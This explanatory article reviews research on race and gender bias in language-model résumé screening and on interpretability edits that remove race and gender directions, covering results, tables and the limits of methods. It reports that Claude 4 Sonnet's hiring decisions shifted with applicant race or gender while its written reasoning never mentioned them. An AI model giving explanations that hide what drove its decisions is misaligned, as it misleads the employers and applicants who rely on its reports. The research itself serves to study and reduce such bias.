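An employer who screens applicants with a language model needs to know whether race or gender changes who gets an interview. The employer can test this by changing the name on a résumé and rerunning the model, but not by probing the model's representations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses this test to evaluate an edit that removes one direction for race and one for gender inside the model. In the paper's main test, the edit cut average racial gaps from 2 to 12 percentage points down to less than 1 point, even though it is cruder than LEACE and may leave nonlinear traces of both attributes.

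### Résumés that differ only in a name

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from the information technology category of a public collection. They made versions of each that differed only in signals of race and gender, such as the name and pronouns. The model received a résumé and a job description, then output yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. Each group had about 222 applications, so one changed decision moves the gap in interview rates between groups by about 0.45 percentage points.

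Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the average racial gap was about 2 points or less in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to 11.6 under the same anti-bias instructions.

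The gaps favored Black applicants over White ones and, usually by less, women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description didn't remove the gaps. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average racial gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points with the same description. The models' written explanations didn't reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

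### Editing every token at every layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a representation of each token at each layer. Karvonen and Marks edited all of these representations. They found the directions in a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, to test whether the edit would carry over to real résumés. At each layer, they did the following for each attribute:

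1. They averaged the representations over all tokens, separately for the two groups, to get r₁ and r₀.
2. They divided each number in r₁ − r₀ by that number's standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
3. They computed the midpoint of the two groups' average projection scores, b = (r₁·u + r₀·u)/2.
4. As the model read a résumé, they replaced each representation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

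With one attribute, this sets every representation's projection score to the same value, b. If the two groups' average scores are 4 and 6, setting every score to 5 moves a typical representation by about 1, whereas an ordinary projection would set the score to 0 and move it by about 5. In early trials, setting the scores to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the difference between the group means. If the means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u is about (0.894, 0.447), and the means still differ by (−0.2, 0.4) after the edit. A linear probe could detect that difference.

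### Interview rates before and after

The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the model favored Black applicants. Each pair of numbers shows the gap before and after the edit.

| Model | Meta | General Motors, top 10% only | Meta, college as the only clue |
|---|---|---|---|
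| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 5.3, 0.5 | 2.3, 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 5.3, −0.6 | 7.6, −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.0 | 2.6, 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 5.7, 0.2 | 7.6, −1.0 |

In the last column, the résumés were anonymous but listed a college affiliation. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, represented Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory represented White ones. The edit used race directions from unrelated scenarios and still removed most of the original gap, which suggests that race accounted for a large part of it, even though the colleges also differ in prestige.

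The evidence for gender is weaker. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points, but that is true only of averages in which opposite gaps cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. With Meta's description, the average size of its gender gaps, regardless of which group they favored, fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3, while that of its racial gaps fell from 10.3 points to 1.6.

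Removing the race and gender directions reduced general ability only slightly in most models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many applicants the models accepted. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's average interview rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, while Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. This fits Mistral Small, which accepted 34% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants before the edit and about 33% of both afterward. But Gemma-3 12B became more lenient toward both groups, going from 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants to 67% of each, which correcting bias doesn't explain. The résumés had no labels for who deserved an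 interview, so the experiment can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

### Why a crude edit can be enough

The name test measures only what reaches the answer. Suppose that changing the applicant's race shifts a representation by δ, and that the later layers turn a representation v into a score F(v) for "yes" over "no". For a small shift, the score changes by about

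∇F(v)·δ.

The edit removes the part of δ that lies along u. If the later layers respond to race mainly along u, little of the effect remains, even if a nonlinear attacker could detect race from other parts of δ. The attacker is trained on what is left after the edit, whereas the later layers keep the weights they had before it.

This protection could therefore weaken if a company trained the edited model further, as it did when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier. The edit can also fail from the start if the model doesn't use the direction u, as happened with the direction that best predicted birth years in Llama-2.

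### How later layers can recover an attribute

The number of edited layers matters because each layer of a language model adds information to the representations. Its attention step copies information from other tokens, and a small nonlinear network then processes each token separately. If an engineer edits only the final token, a later layer can copy information about race from the unedited token "Tamika". Even if she edits every token at one layer, a later layer can recompute race from the remaining information that identifies the name.

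Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how well BERT's later layers recover information removed from an earlier one. They used INLP to remove linear information about parts of speech from one layer, then trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points after removal from any of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points after removal from a layer closer to the output. Later layers recovered much less when the researchers hid the word itself, leaving BERT only its context. In that setting, after removal from the second layer, later probes reached just 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech.

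Belrose and colleagues use a method they call concept scrubbing to try to prevent later layers from recovering the erased attribute. They apply *LEACE* to each layer in turn, fitting each eraser after the earlier layers have been edited. Erasers fitted on the unedited model could miss differences between groups that arise only after those edits. Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer, but their procedure doesn't fit each edit to the already edited model.

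Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the language model Pythia 12B raised its prediction error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. Predicting from token frequencies alone gives an error of 2.66, so the scrubbed model did worse than one that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain that by itself, so scrubbing probably damaged other computations. The three LLaMA models did better after scrubbing, with errors of 1.73 to 1.96, compared with 2.90 for token frequencies alone. Belrose and colleagues recommend testing the method on narrower concepts.

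### Removing the attribute or swapping the input

Researchers can test whether a model uses an attribute by removing it from the representation or changing it in the input, then checking whether the output changes. Elazar and Ravfogel's group calls the first approach amnesic probing. They removed various properties from BERT's 768-dimensional last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% before any removal.

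| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterward | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The random directions are the same kind of control that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used. For basic parts of speech, removing the property's own directions did much more harm than removing random ones. For grammatical relations, the comparison shows almost nothing because both removals deleted nearly everything. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm, so this is another case where the model doesn't use information that a probe can read.

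Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether the removal had also deleted correlated features, the problem that Kumar and colleagues later studied. They gave BERT the true label of each word and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for basic parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had deleted other useful features too. The control somewhat overstates the recovery, because retraining can repair unrelated damage. Adding the labels and retraining without removing anything raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original.

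Erasing more dimensions than necessary can change an engineer's conclusion about where a model uses certain information. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the INLP method had its largest effect at layer 6, but LEACE, which deletes far fewer dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 11.

Swapping the input avoids this problem because it leaves the model intact. But it tests only the signal that is swapped, and changing a name can also change the age or social class it suggests. The swap also requires a believable replacement, which is much easier to produce for a name than for the torso in a chest X-ray.

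Karvonen and Marks combined the two approaches by editing the representations and then swapping the names on the résumés. Damage to other features matters less in this design because the outcome is the difference between the model's answers to two versions of the same résumé. But if the damaged model gives everyone the same answer, the edit can wrongly appear to have removed the bias.

### A hiring model that rejected everyone

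This happened to Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short profiles of imaginary applicants to universities and jobs. They searched for a set of directions in which swapping two applicants' components had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. Unlike comparing group averages, this method is meant to find what the model uses. Their edit covered 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, at one layer and only at the final token.

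For university admissions, replacing each applicant's component with the average over all races cut Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8, on a scale from 0 to 50. For hiring, projecting out the 500 dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant, which brought the score to zero. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect, as did several anti-bias instructions. These models are useless for screening, but an engineer who looked only at the gap between groups would have chosen one of them.

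The admissions edit also failed when Nguyen and Tan rewrote the same kind of profile as a bulleted list. Gemma's acceptance rate then fell from 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over much better from artificial scenarios to real résumés. It changes one direction per attribute, which disturbs a model less than changing 500 dimensions, and it applies to every token, so no skipped token can still carry information about race. But their models were also much larger, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

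### Equal decisions despite a race signal

A later study of mortgage decisions suggests that the choice of layers matters as well as their number. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with typically White names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. But the average difference between its representations of the paired applications grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then nearly vanished in the last.

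They then added multiples of this difference to the representations of 32 approved applicants with White names. At layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Doing the same in late layers had little effect, although the difference there was much larger. An engineer who removed race only from the late layers could delete a strong signal without changing any decision. The sensitive layers came later in Qwen 2.5, so the right layers for one model may not be right for another.

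Tripathy and Buckmann regard the hidden signal as a bias that the model suppresses. The evidence for this is limited, because a push 40 times the usual difference takes the model far from any state that a real application would produce. Adding late-layer differences at layer 24 also changed more decisions than adding the same multiple of layer 24's own difference, but the late-layer differences are much longer, so the same multiple is a bigger push. The experiment shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the applicant's race normally does. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found that representations distinguished groups in a hiring task, although hiring rates did not differ significantly.

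### Newer models and anonymous résumés

The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured may differ in current models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, it found a gap of 2.12 points in favor of White applicants in 2023, a gap of 0.61 points in favor of Black applicants in 2024, and no gap in 2026. That is encouraging, but Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap until they added details about the employer.

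The change in direction may come from the training that companies use to make models behave well. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, after finding that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that such training shifted models' internal representations of race and gender toward higher odds of being hired, but shifted disability toward lower odds. An edit limited to race and gender would not address the penalty for disabled applicants.

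Two other papers also found that anti-bias instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women on Japanese résumés and that telling the models to be fair didn't fix this. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that none of the prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently.

Even without a name, a résumé can reveal an applicant's race or gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. For gender, its F1 score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four kinds of clue.

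These clues also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version without them, the win rates of the most and least favored groups differed by 6.5 points on average. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian clues generally did best, and those with Malay and Indian clues worst. An employer might reasonably value a robotics club, so some of the gap could reflect skills. But when the résumés differed only in a language the job didn't require, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested this way.

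Karvonen and Marks's college results suggest that internal editing could reduce such gaps, since their edit worked even when no name indicated race. But their directions separate only Black from White and male from female, so an engineer in Singapore would have to find new directions and test them on local résumés.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tries a method that doesn't require access to a model's internals. The model can send the case, with race and gender deleted, to a copy of itself and use the copy's answer. When researchers told two models to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what they would have decided without knowing either, the models consulted a copy only 8% to 35% of the time. An employer could make this step automatic, but the copy could still infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant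 speaks.
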